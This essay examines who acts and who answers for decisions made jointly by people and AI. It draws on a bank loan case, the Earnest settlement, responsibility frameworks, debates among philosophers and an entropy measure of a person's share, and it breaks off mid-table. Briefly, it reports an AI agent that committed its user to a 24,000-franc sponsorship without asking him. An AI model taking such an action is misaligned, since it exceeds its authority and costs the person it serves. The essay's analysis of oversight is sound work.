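# Who is the agent when a human and an AI make a decision together

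## What it means for a person and an AI to decide together

Banks, hospitals, employers and software companies now make many decisions with the help of artificial intelligence (AI). An AI system scores a loan application, flags a shadow on a scan, ranks job candidates or drafts a change to a program, and a person then approves the result or does not overrule it. In a *joint decision*, both a person and an AI shape the content, regardless of who formally makes the decision. Philosophers, lawyers, engineers and psychologists have all asked who acts in these decisions and who should answer for them. Committees and companies have long raised similar questions, because they produce decisions that no single member made. AI adds a new difficulty because nobody has settled what kind of agent, if any, a machine is.

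A decision is joint when an AI answers the question the person is supposed to decide, for example by returning "decline" for an applicant. Using a spreadsheet to calculate the applicant's debts as a share of income doesn't make the decision joint, because the spreadsheet only supplies a fact.

### A loan decision with no decisive act

Suppose a bank screens loan applications with an AI model bought from a vendor. The model reads each file and recommends approving or declining it. A loan officer sees the recommendation, can depart from it, and signs the decision. Later, an internal audit finds that the bank has been turning down qualified applicants from one legally protected group. The officer says she followed the workflow. The vendor says its model only made recommendations. The compliance unit goes through the records and cannot find one decisive act that caused the harm. The case is awkward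 because everyone in it may be telling the truth. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), a study of blame, opens with a similar case.

In a similar case in Massachusetts, the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations that its AI underwriting models could harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Part of the alleged harm came from one variable in the model, the average rate of loan defaults at the applicant's college. *Disparate Impact Lives*, by the law firm Paul Hastings, explains that using this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. A person handling a single application would not have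 seen this pattern. Regulators also faulted the company's process for overrides, meaning human decisions that depart from the AI's recommendation, as the National Law Review reported in *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI-Based Fair Lending Violations*.

### The stages of a decision

A decision is a process, not the single moment the compliance unit was looking for. Engineers have been dividing that process into parts for some time. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives designers a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) summarises the framework's four functions as acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the action. Each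 can run anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic.

Those four functions describe how a system handles a case once someone has told it what to look for. To determine who acted, one also has to ask who set the question and the criteria before the first application arrived, who proposed an option, who chose it, and who has to answer for the result.

| Stage | In the loan case | Who holds it there | Who else could |
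|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the question and criteria | Settling what counts as a good risk and which data may bear on it | The bank's managers and the vendor's developers | The AI, if it infers criteria from past loans |
| Gathering information | Collecting income, debts and credit history | The bank's software | The officer, by interviewing the applicant |
| Analysing it | Estimating the chance of default | The AI | The officer |
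| Proposing options | Putting forward "approve" or "decline" | The AI | The officer, with the AI as a check |
| Choosing | Settling on one and signing | The officer | The AI, for applications that a fixed rule covers |
| Carrying out | Paying the money or sending the refusal | The bank's software | The officer |
| Answering for it | Explaining the refusal and correcting it if it was wrong | The officer towards the applicant, the bank towards regulators | The vendor, where a contract or a law requires it |

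The stage in the top row is easy to overlook because the criteria seem settled by the time a file reaches the officer. In the Earnest case, the choice of a college's default rate as a criterion shaped decisions before anyone looked at an applicant. An AI can also influence this stage. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) traced who introduced each goal and requirement in 638 logs of people working with chatbots on programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Its automated method, which used language models as judges, attributed 11 to 26 per cent of the goal-shaping to the AI. The AI rarely set the overall aim, but its share grew as the goals became more specific, and in data analysis it eventually introduced more requirements than the users did. The logs come largely from models of the GPT-4o generation, so the shares may well differ today. The pattern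 fits lending uncomfortably well, because managers ask for borrowers who will repay and the harmful detail enters when that goal is made more specific.

When a person and an AI decide together, one may propose the option that the other chooses. *Atria Dawn* (2026) describes a language model for research work and analyses 769 task records from 56 people on the project. In 55.4 per cent of decisions about methods, an AI proposed the option and a person selected it. AI supplied only 16.9 per cent of the proposals about goals or scope. People made the final choice in 85.5 per cent of decisions about methods and 93.4 per cent of those about goals. These figures rest on the participants' own accounts, and few researchers would want to report that their software chose for them. Even so, a record of only who made each choice would omit the fact that AI proposed most of the methods.

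An early stage of a decision can also limit the options at a later one. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) describes a hiring process in which people at a selection meeting choose from a ranking that an AI has generated. They exercise real judgement, but only about the candidates above the cut-off, because they never see the others. The same thing happens when a lender applies an automatic rule before a loan officer reviews applications. Earnest allegedly had such a rule, which rejected any applicant without at least a green card.

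So when something goes wrong, each stage raises a different question. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests three that fit the bank. Was the prediction accurate, and fair to each group? Was the recommendation based on grounds that a lender may lawfully use? Did the person who adopted it exercise judgement, and could they override it in practice as well as on paper?

### Four ways of working together

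The people who build and buy the system largely determine who holds which stage. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can set an AI's autonomy, meaning how far they design it to run without its user, separately from its capability. The paper describes five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show that these roles are a matter of design, it applies all five to the same AI and the same request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI. Four arrangements cover most of what matters for the loan officer.

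In the first arrangement, the AI advises and the person chooses. Feng and colleagues' operator plans the work and calls on the AI for a search or a summary, and the AI leaves questions of preference alone. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who use AI in healthcare, finance and management, and found this arrangement among the doctors. "We make the final call," a radiologist told them. At the bank, the officer would read the file, form a view and then consult the model for a second opinion.

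The AI has more influence over the decision when it proposes and the person approves. An AI built for a user who acts as an approver picks a format for the finished report and asks the user to confirm it, whereas one built for a user who acts as a consultant might ask what the user wants from the report. The loan officer who acts as an approver opens a file and sees that the AI has already proposed "decline". Feng and colleagues warn that a disengaged approver may start approving proposals without examining them.

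These two arrangements can look identical from the outside, because in both a person signs off on a recommendation shown on a screen. Lee and colleagues distinguish them by asking who has to justify themselves. For the doctors, overriding the system was an ordinary part of the job. But a recruiting director said that once the AI's recommendation had appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." The vendor's defense that its model only recommended therefore does little to establish who made the decision, which depends largely on what happened to loan officers who disagreed with the model.

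An AI may also act while the person supervises. Douer and Meyer call this supervisory control: the person sets high-level goals, monitors the system and intervenes if necessary. Feng and colleagues' observer is the extreme case, able to read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch but with no other control. A bank working this way would let the model approve and decline on its own and have the officer review a sample. Firms can drift into supervision without choosing it. On the *Atria Dawn* project, the median number of AI actions per human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5 over four weeks in August and September 2026, among 22 participants. Many researchers there let their AI agents skip requests for permission so that long runs would not stall, so the limits of the AI's authority were set more by convenience than by deliberate choice.

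Finally, a person and an AI may revise a shared draft until nobody can separate their contributions, a condition that Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, calls "contribution dissolution". For example, the officer drafts a paragraph of the credit memo for a small business, the AI rewrites the section on risk, and she corrects a figure and asks for a firmer conclusion. Counting keystrokes would be misleading, because a person may write every sentence while the AI supplies the angle and the criteria, or the AI may write nearly everything while carrying out a plan the person had already formed. Of 354 AI outputs that were substantially revised on the *Atria Dawn* project, for instance, the AI made the changes after human feedback in 75.4 per cent of cases, and a person edited directly in 19.2 per cent.

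A recent method tries to recover the shares from the finished text by measuring how much a person's prompt helps a language model predict that text. The text's total surprisal, I(y), measures how unexpected its words are to the model, and I(y|x) is the surprisal that remains once the model has seen the prompt x. The human share is 1 − I(y|x)/I(y). If the prompt cuts the surprisal from 100 units to 40, the person gets credit for 60 per cent.

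Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) show in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* that this measure is easy to manipulate. They put eight random identifiers, such as PX-7A9-A11, into the prompt and asked the AI to copy them into a news article. The strings add nothing to the story, but they account for a large share of the credit because they are nearly impossible to guess without the prompt and nearly certain with it. For one model, the same articles averaged 85 per cent human when the evaluator saw the whole prompt and 15 per cent when it saw the prompt without the strings. A better formula would not solve the problem, because a transcript does not show who wrote the prompt. Amin and colleagues prove that if a machine could have written it, any method that relies on the transcript alone must in the worst case be wrong by at least half the contribution at stake. Logs of how the text was produced would help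 with that, but they would not resolve Ye's main worry, an "unowned judgment" that no person or institution is prepared to stand behind.

### Five kinds of responsibility

The parties at the bank are using the word "responsible" in more than one sense. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated its several meanings with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Deborah G. Johnson retells in her encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, because that was his job. His drinking was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he blamed the winter storms. Doctors held him responsible for his actions, since he was sane. The courts found him responsible too, and he was morally responsible for many deaths. Nearly all of these kinds of responsibility fall on the captain himself, whereas at the bank they are divided among different parties.

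*Role responsibility* is the set of duties that go with a position. The officer's duty is to assess each application, the compliance unit's is to catch unlawful patterns, and the vendor's is to deliver a model fit for its purpose.

*Causal responsibility* is how far a party's contribution determined the outcome. It requires neither fault nor a mind, so the captain could blame a storm, and an AI can bear it just as a person can. Douer and Meyer give three reasons why someone who holds the role may have little causal influence. The officer may lack the authority to act, if the bank tells her to handle every file but forbids her to reverse a refusal. She may have the authority but be unable to use it because she cannot see how the model reached its answer. Or she may have both authority and understanding but still make little difference because of chance factors in the system or its environment.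 In all three cases, the law may still hold her fully responsible.

Someone has *moral responsibility* for something when it is appropriate to praise or blame them for it. On Johnson's account, people are typically blameworthy when they could understand and control their behaviour, did something they were not supposed to do, and thereby caused the harm. The officer meets the first condition, but whether she meets the second depends on whether following the workflow was a failure of duty. The AI helped to cause the harm but does not obviously meet the first condition. The developers may have picked a variable in good faith. If no one meets all three conditions, the bank has a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which someone ought to be responsible but no one fairly can be. Just as possibly, several people each meet the conditions in part.

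*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate or be punished for a harm. It can attach without blame. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm that a defective product does even if it took every possible step to make the product safe. In Massachusetts the lender paid the settlement, but that alone doesn't show which of its employees, if any, did wrong.

*Accountability* is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to correct it if it was wrong. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) treats it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an auditor or a parliament. The actor must explain its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens argues that without the possibility of consequences, the actor is only providing information. By this standard, printing the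 reasons for a refusal does not make an AI accountable for it.

The bankers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed had this duty without the power to decide. Automated underwriting systems approved or denied each loan, and the bankers told the applicants. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," said one. A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations, one approved and the other denied, and could only apologize to the second. Others had seen the systems deny loans without considering that medical bills or a natural disaster had caused a bankruptcy, and they had few ways to add that information. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability–authority asymmetry. Interviews with five finance workers can't establish how common it is, but they show that it happens in ordinary lending.

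The audit at the bank also runs into what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which outsiders cannot work out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct. He lists four ways to respond. A regulator can treat the bank as a single actor and fine it. It can blame the head of lending first and then work down the chain of command. It could in theory hold any member of the lending team responsible for everything the team did, which is quick but mostly unjust. Or it can judge each person by what they actually did. Bovens thinks this last approach is morally far better, but it needs the information the compliance unit could not find.

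### One agent, two, or none

There are several possible answers to the question of who turned down the applicants. One is that a single agent did. That agent might be the officer, using the model much as she would use a calculator, or the bank, acting through its staff and software, or the officer and the AI as a pair. Another answer is that there were two agents, each of which did part of the work. A third is that nobody made the decision as a whole, and that managers, developers, a model and an officer each supplied a part of it.

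The choice depends partly on how "agent" is defined. Feng and colleagues require only the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and they use "intention" loosely enough to include software. Lee and colleagues attribute agency to a system when its outputs suggest, decide or direct what people do at work. The bank's model fits both definitions fairly easily. That makes it at most a *minimal agent*, a system that represents its surroundings, has goals and acts on them, but that no one can blame. A *moral agent* also has the capacities that moral responsibility requires. The officer is the only clear example among the parties to a single loan file, though she may have had the least influence over which applicants the bank refused.

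## Four candidates for the agent: the person, the AI, the pair and the organisation

The loan officer is clearly an agent, because she has beliefs about the applicant, wants to do her job properly, and can sign or refuse to sign. It is harder to show that the AI, the officer and the AI as a pair, or the bank is an agent, and much of the argument starts from one short definition.

### What it takes to be an agent

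Christian List and Philip Pettit, philosophers who study how companies and states can act, gave three conditions for agency in their book *Group Agency* (2011). As Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, sets them out, an agent has:

- states that represent how things stand around it;
- states that specify how things ought to be, in other words goals;
- the capacity to work from both, and to step in when the world fails to match the goal.

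In an example from List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants a cup and goes to fetch it meets all three conditions. So does a very simple robot that Pettit imagines, which roams a room, looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. Köhler thinks AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, also meets them. It tracks the state of the board, aims to win and picks moves that tend to lead to a win.

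Köhler relies here on functionalism, the view that what makes something a belief or a goal is its role in a system, whatever the system is made of. Daniel Dennett's test is even less demanding. As List explains it, an entity is an intentional agent if people can predict its behaviour well, across a wide range of situations, by treating it as one. A volcano fails this test because physics predicts its behaviour better. Sceptics reply that a thermostat also looks as if it is trying to keep a room warm, and that a system with real goals must represent them internally.

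In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for such representations in a language model that writes code. They gave it 253 task descriptions, each listing two to four steps, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. Just before the model began a step, they recorded the output of 122 of its attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier text to the current position. They then fed the recording into a separate run of the same model and asked it what operation was under way. It described the coming step correctly about 60 per cent of the time when the recording was made at the end of the previous line, and over 90 per cent when it was made three tokens before the step began. When they inserted the recording into a half-written program in another programming language, the model usually carried out the same step there.

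That is decent evidence of a goal that comes before the action and can be reached in more than one way. But the goal comes from the user. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps re-reading the instructions, compares them with the code so far and does what remains, rather than carrying the goal forward from word to word. Models of this size also don't reliably hold on to a goal when they meet an obstacle.

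A credit-scoring model is a doubtful candidate for agency by List and Pettit's standard. It represents the applicant, in a sense, but it only returns a recommendation and does nothing further if the bank's loans turn out badly. Köhler warns that not every program built with machine learning is an agent, and List would call some of the weaker systems advanced tools. An AI agent that writes software is a much better candidate. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, reads files, changes them, runs tests and tries again when the tests fail. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which each user prompt led to around ten actions on average.

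None of this makes the coding agent a moral agent. Dogs and young children are minimal agents too, and Köhler assumes without argument that current AI belongs with them. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) comes closer to a test by saying that a responsible agent can understand criticism of what it does, and can defend or change its conduct on principle. His example, a self-driving car, failed because it could not discuss the reasons for its driving. A language model can discuss the code it writes and often changes it when criticised, so the test no longer separates people from machines as cleanly as it did in 2017. Whether the model understands the criticism remains in dispute. List thinks that artificial systems might qualify as moral agents under certain conditions.

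### A collaborator under supervision

If the AI is only a minimal agent, it can't answer for what it does. Some philosophers had concluded that perhaps nobody can, because the machine acts on its own and no human controls or foresees its behaviour. Nyholm argues against that conclusion by denying that the machine acts on its own.

Nyholm's opening premise describes the kind of agency a self-driving car has. The car pursues a destination using a model of its surroundings, and it follows the traffic rules. People supervise it, either a driver who can take the wheel or engineers who monitor its performance and update its software. He calls this supervised and deferential agency.

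He then argues that this kind of agency is a way of acting together with the supervisor. Supervision alone is not enough, since a child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is still playing on her own. But if a parent tells the child to rake the leaves and watches to see that she does it properly, they are gardening together, even if the child does most of the work. The difference is who chose the goal. A car resembles the child with the rake because it does not decide to go to the grocery store or choose the traffic rules.

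The last premise concerns responsibility within a collaboration. In one example, an adult comes up with the idea of robbing a bank and supervises while a child holds the gun and does most of the work. Hardly anyone would blame the child more than the adult, who started and managed the robbery and is the only one of the two capable of moral responsibility. If people and machines collaborate in the same way, the people who start, supervise and manage the collaboration are responsible for what the machine does. This mostly replaces the worry that no one is responsible with the question of which person is.

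Two crashes from 2016 show why that question is still difficult. In February a Google test car hit a bus, and Google accepted some of the responsibility. In May a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck, killing the man in the car, and Tesla said that the customer was "always in control and responsible." Nyholm thinks either answer can be right, depending on the case. If the person in the car supervises the driving and would take over when necessary, that person is responsible. If the makers monitor the car's performance and keep adjusting it to their own standards, responsibility shifts towards them.

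To find the right human, Nyholm would ask who supervises the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it, and who understands roughly how it works. At the bank, no single person or group fits all of these descriptions. The officer supervises the model one file at a time, but only the managers can withdraw it, and it follows their preferences and those of its developers. The compliance unit is best placed to see a pattern across files, and the vendor knows most about how the model works. Nyholm admits that such cases are hard. When a company keeps updating a car that someone else owns, the owner sets the goal and the company sets the means, and Nyholm does not try to settle which of them is more responsible.

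### Or a trained dog

Köhler accepts that AI has supervised agency but denies that the AI and its supervisor therefore act together. Philosophers broadly agree that a shared intention distinguishes two people going for a walk together from two who happen to be walking side by side, but they disagree about what a shared intention is. Margaret Gilbert holds that it involves commitments that oblige each party to the other, so only a being that can have obligations could take part. John Searle treats it as a basic biological phenomenon. Both views rule out AI without any need to examine what it can do, so Köhler turns to Michael Bratman, whose account is the most favourable to Nyholm.

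On Bratman's account, two people share an intention to go for a walk when:

- each of them intends that *they* go for a walk;
- each intends that they do so because of both these intentions, and through sub-plans that mesh;
- all of this is common knowledge between them.

Sub-plans mesh when there is some way of carrying them all out. If one walker wants to follow the river and the other wants to be home by noon, their sub-plans mesh as long as the river path is short enough.

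Köhler then returns to the self-driving car. The passenger may intend to use the car to get home, and the car may intend only to reach a certain address. Neither has to intend that *they* drive home for the car to do its job well. The passenger chose the destination and supervises the drive, so the case counts against Nyholm's claim even when the supervisor sets the goal.

Nyholm had hierarchical groups in mind, in which some members have authority over others, so Köhler also tries Scott Shapiro's extension of Bratman's account. In a hierarchy, the subordinate adopts the superior's orders as sub-plans of her own, and both of them know this. Their plans mesh through orders instead of negotiation. But both parties must still intend the joint activity, and the car can operate without that intention.

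Köhler's own model for AI is the working animal, such as a dog that finds drugs or a horse that carries a rider. These animals are minimal agents under supervision, and we don't need a theory of collaboration to work out who is responsible when a police dog bites a bystander. People who train dogs for sale must train them well enough for the job, make sure a handler can control them, reduce the dangers and warn the buyer about those that remain. Handlers must know the risks and keep the dog away from work where they are too high. Köhler thinks the designers and users of AI have similar but stricter duties, because they have more control over a machine than anyone has over an animal.

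On this view, it makes no moral difference that the instrument is an agent. If a dog and a machine with no agency each carry a five per cent chance of hurting a bystander, using one is no better or worse than using the other. The AI's unpredictability does not excuse the user either. Someone who sends an armed robot into battle knowing that nobody can predict what it will do is responsible because doing so is reckless. If the risk was low and everybody took due care, the harm was an accident, and Köhler sees nothing troubling about an accident for which no one is responsible. He even reinterprets the bank robbery as a case in which the adult uses the child as an instrument.

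Nyholm and Köhler both place responsibility on humans, but their dispute still matters to the loan officer. Nyholm's argument starts from whoever supervises the machine, and officially she does. Köhler's starts from duties of care, which also fall on the vendor that trained the model and on the bank that chose it and told her to follow its recommendations.

That picture is odd because both philosophers have in mind a person who sets a goal and a machine that pursues it, whereas in the loan office the machine proposes a decision and the person carries it out. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a paper on legal liability for harm involving AI agents, distinguishes these two arrangements. When a person asks an AI to book a flight, the person controls what happens and the AI controls how. When lawyers file a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT invented, as in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*,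 the AI supplies the content and the people act on it. A loan officer who signs a refusal the AI recommended is closer to those lawyers than to a passenger or a dog handler.

### Do AI agents share plans with their users?

Köhler's argument also rests on an engineering prediction that most AI would not need to act jointly with anyone, because it would only have to perform a service. This was reasonable for self-driving cars in 2020, but it is less obviously true of AI agents in 2026 that draw up plans and stop to consult the user about them.

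The evidence is best for meshing sub-plans. In the Claude Code sessions, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions. This division leaves many sub-plans to fit together, and Claude Code helps by asking the user questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined why Claude Code stops work before a person interrupts it. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 per cent), while other reasons included clarifying a vague or incomplete request (13 per cent) and seeking approval (11 per cent).

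Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users adjusted too, and when they interrupted, it was most often to supply missing technical context or a correction. An AI classified the sessions to produce these figures, and some of the stops may reflect how Anthropic designed the product. Even so, the figures show the user and the AI changing their plans to suit each other, which the passenger and the car in Köhler's example never had to do.

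The plans do not always mesh. Yao recounts a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. A man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He and the agent had the same goal, but the agent adopted the sponsorship as a sub-plan without consulting him.

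Bratman's requirement that each party intend that *they* act is harder to test. Sen Sharma and colleagues found goals such as checking whether a word is a palindrome, and nothing in these goals refers to a partner. Successful coordination is not enough to show that the requirement is met. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents had their own assigned tasks and access to a common data store, which nobody had presented to them as shared. When a list showed an agent that another agent had left an entry, an agent then read another agent's entry in 213 of 215 test worlds, and in 280 of 286 in a second version of the experiment. The agents succeeded jointly only through that store. However, much of this depended on an ordinary workflow instruction, and the study does not conclude that the agents intended to coordinate.

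The evidence on common knowledge points against the AI. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) gave two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, the same stories before a communication game. When nobody told the models that they had these stories in common, they showed little sign of working it out. Both models date from 2025 and played with other machines, so the result may not apply to a newer agent working with a person. A coding agent can also avoid this problem by showing its plan and waiting for a yes, so that both parties see the plan and the answer. But people often turn this step off. Claude Code's most experienced users had every action approved automatically in more than 40 per cent of sessions.

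Yao concludes that AI agents create a "functional illusion" of shared activity. On this view, the agents adjust to feedback and break a user's goal into steps, so users trust them as they would a competent partner, but there is no real intention that *we* do this. Yao may be right, but offers little argument for the claim, and the work cited in support dates from 2004.

Köhler's point about concepts still holds, because an AI can be supervised without acting together with its supervisor. His prediction looks weaker for agents that plan, and he left open whether some AI might one day meet Bratman's conditions. Meeting them would not make the AI blameworthy. It would still be a minimal agent, like the child in the bank robbery, and the person would still have to answer for what the two of them did.

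### The pair as one agent

Even a perfect collaboration involves two agents. A bolder proposal is that the officer and the AI together form a single agent. Cooperation alone does not make them one. List points out that workers on strike, or villagers who jointly provide a public good, remain separate agents even when they share intentions. The more promising argument draws on the philosophy of mind and treats the AI as part of the person who uses it.

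In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers argued that a mind can extend beyond the skull. Their best-known example compares two people who want to visit a museum. Inga remembers the address. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in the notebook he always carries and uses to record what he learns. Clark and Chalmers hold that the entry does for Otto what memory does for Inga. If the role a thing plays is what makes it part of a belief, then Otto believed the museum was at that address before he opened the notebook, and the notebook is part of his mind.

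The Brains Blog's *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* quotes the conditions that Clark and Chalmers set for a useful object, such as Otto's notebook, to count as part of a person's mind. The notebook is a constant in Otto's life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant. He can easily get at the information in it, and he automatically endorses what he finds. He also endorsed that information in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

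The philosopher Pii Telakivi applies the idea to AI in *AI-extenders and moral responsibility*, which considers tools so tightly coupled with a person that the two form a hybrid system. A loan officer and her model could well fit that description. She consults it on every file, sees its answer before she has finished reading, and on a busy day accepts whatever it recommends.

But a rubber-stamper also accepts whatever the model recommends. Suppose a second officer reads the file, doubts the recommendation and telephones the applicant's employer. She does not endorse the model's output automatically, so the model is not part of her mind. By this standard, the less an officer examines the model's recommendations, the stronger the case that she and the model are a single agent and that she decided with an extended mind.

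A defender could accept this and conclude that, if the model is part of the careless officer's mind, its mistakes are hers, and "the system told me to" is no better an excuse than "I misremembered". That has some appeal as a rule for people who sign things without reading them. Taken literally, though, it also makes the lending criteria hers, even though she has never seen them and might reject them if she did.

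The requirement of past endorsement offers a better answer. Otto can trust his notebook without checking it because he checked the information when he wrote it down. The officer has never considered the model's verdict on this applicant until it appears, so her automatic acceptance isn't based on any earlier judgement. Clark and Chalmers were unsure about this requirement, because people may have beliefs that they never consciously endorsed. Without it, however, their account does not easily distinguish Otto's trust from the officer's negligence.

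If we keep the condition, the extended mind thesis applies to an AI that retrieves the officer's own notes or reminds her how she handled a similar case last year, but not to an AI that reaches a new verdict. A decision is joint only when the AI answers the question that the person is supposed to decide, so the pair looks most like one agent when the decision is not joint. If anyone endorsed the model's criteria in advance, it was the bank, which bought the model and put it into the workflow.

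### The bank as the agent

People often say that a bank wants or believes something, and List argues that this is more than shorthand for the wishes of its managers. Economists explain how firms behave by treating them as agents that pursue profit, and scholars of international relations explain how states behave by treating them as strategists. If researchers can make sense of an organisation's behaviour only by treating it as an agent, they have a provisional reason to believe that it is one. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment don't qualify as an agent, because treating them as one would explain nothing.

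A group's procedures can also produce decisions that none of its members would have made. The article *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility* counts this as strong evidence that a group agent exists in addition to its members. For example, a credit committee might have three members, one of them an AI. Its rules require a loan applicant to have a steady income, enough collateral and a sound business plan, and the committee votes on each requirement separately.

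| Member | Steady income? | Enough collateral? | Sound plan? | Own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | No | Yes | Yes | Decline |
| Officer | Yes | No | Yes | Decline |
| AI model | Yes | Yes | No | Decline |
| Committee, by majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Approve |

The committee approves a loan that each of its members would decline. An applicant who asked which member had approved it would get no answer, even though every vote was on record.

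With an AI member, the committee is a *mixed group*, an organised group of humans and AIs. The philosopher David Storrs-Fox expects many large organisations to become mixed groups as AI agents take over the work of engineers, managers and inspectors. In his 2024 essay *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, he asks whether anyone could fairly blame such a group.

Storrs-Fox begins with a group of humans. Britain's National Health Service gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients despite a known risk of infection, and an official report in 2024 found that the state had covered this up. Many people contributed, but some played small parts, some worked under heavy pressure and some understood little of the situation, so their individual shares of blame may fall well short of the wrong that patients suffered. He thinks that only the group, the British state, is fully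 culpable. List (2019) likewise argues in *Group Responsibility* that organised groups can bear responsibility that does not reduce to that of their members.

A group can be culpable only if it has some grasp of moral matters. A dog that dirties the carpet is not guilty, because it has no such grasp. A company gets this grasp from its people. Employees of the aircraft maker Boeing can recognise that the company has cut too many corners, and Boeing can act on that by hiring more experienced safety inspectors. Adding AI members need not remove this grasp, since the remaining humans can still supply it.

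Storrs-Fox adds the stricter condition that an agent is culpable for a particular act only if it could have applied its moral understanding to *that* act. A mixed group can do this only if humans play an appropriate role in bringing the act about. A company might therefore employ many thoughtful people and still be no more culpable than a dog for something its AI agents did, if none of those people could have affected it.

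Ignoring the AI members and blaming the humans as a smaller group may not avoid the problem, because the humans may not be a group agent. Storrs-Fox supports this with a thought experiment about the left-handed members of a company. They are not a group agent, because they coordinate with one another only as part of the whole company, and they have no goals and perform no actions as left-handers. It is hard to see how replacing all the right-handed members with AI agents would turn the left-handers into an agent. If the human members of a mixed group are in the same position, the mixed group is the only group to blame.

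Storrs-Fox's argument shows that the humans in a mixed group need not form an agent of their own, and he claims only that they fail to in many possible cases. A bank's lending managers hold meetings, set targets and choose vendors, so they may well be a group agent with or without the model. The argument applies better to people scattered along an automated process, such as a developer, an officer and a compliance analyst who have never met.

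Storrs-Fox left for later the question a bank would most need answered, which is what counts as an appropriate role for humans. The programme of the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's 2025 conference, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, lists his talk "Can a Mixed Human-AI Group Agent be Blameworthy?", and his homepage lists a paper on group agency and AI as under review.

In the loan case, an officer who reviews each file can apply moral understanding to a single refusal, but she can't see that the refusals fall mainly on one group. The managers who set the criteria could see this if they asked for the figures. If the managers' position is enough to make the bank culpable, the bank is culpable for the pattern even if it has no loan officers. If culpability for a refusal requires a human who could have stopped it, the bank could reduce its culpability for refusals by automating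 them, though it would still have to answer for the choice to automate.

It also matters whether the model is a member of the bank. If Köhler is right about AI, the model is an unusual instrument and the bank is still an ordinary group of people, just as a police force doesn't become a mixed group when it buys dogs. Storrs-Fox is writing about AI agents that fill roles humans used to hold. A model that only advises an officer probably doesn't fit that description, but one that takes over her job comes much closer. He would like AI agents, as far as possible, to act only as members of mixed groups, so that there is a group to hold responsible for what they do. By his own condition, this will work only if the group keeps people in positions where their moral judgement can still change the outcome.

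## Measuring how much of a decision is the person's

Storrs-Fox recommends keeping people where their judgement can still change the outcome. To do this, a bank would first need to know how much of each decision is the person's. The bank can't tell this from signatures, because an officer who studies every file signs the same form as one who studies none. Engineers have proposed a numerical measure of the person's share, and computer scientists have proposed tests of whether the person made any difference. All of these concern causal responsibility, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same officer.

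### The person's share as leftover uncertainty

Douer and Meyer start from how well an observer could predict the person's choice from the machine's output alone. The person added nothing of her own if the output fully determines the choice, and the choice was entirely hers if the output doesn't help predict it at all.

They express this with entropy, a measure from information theory of how uncertain an outcome is, counted in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, the most that a choice between two options can have. A coin that lands heads 97 times in 100 has an entropy of only about 0.19 bits, because someone who always bet on heads would seldom be wrong. For a choice X whose options have probabilities p(x), the formula is:

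H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about X, on average, once the observer knows Y. If X is the person's choice and Y is the machine's output, and the person has the final word, her share of the decision is:

Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

The result ranges from 0 to 1. The numerator equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), the uncertainty about the person's choice and the machine's output together minus the uncertainty about the machine's output. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) misprints it as H(X,Y) − H(X), which is the uncertainty left about the machine's output once the person's choice is known.

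Suppose the bank's AI recommends approving half of the applicants, and the officer overrides its approvals as often as its rejections. H(X) is then one bit, and her share equals the uncertainty, in bits, about whether she will agree with the AI.

| Officer | Share |
|---|---|
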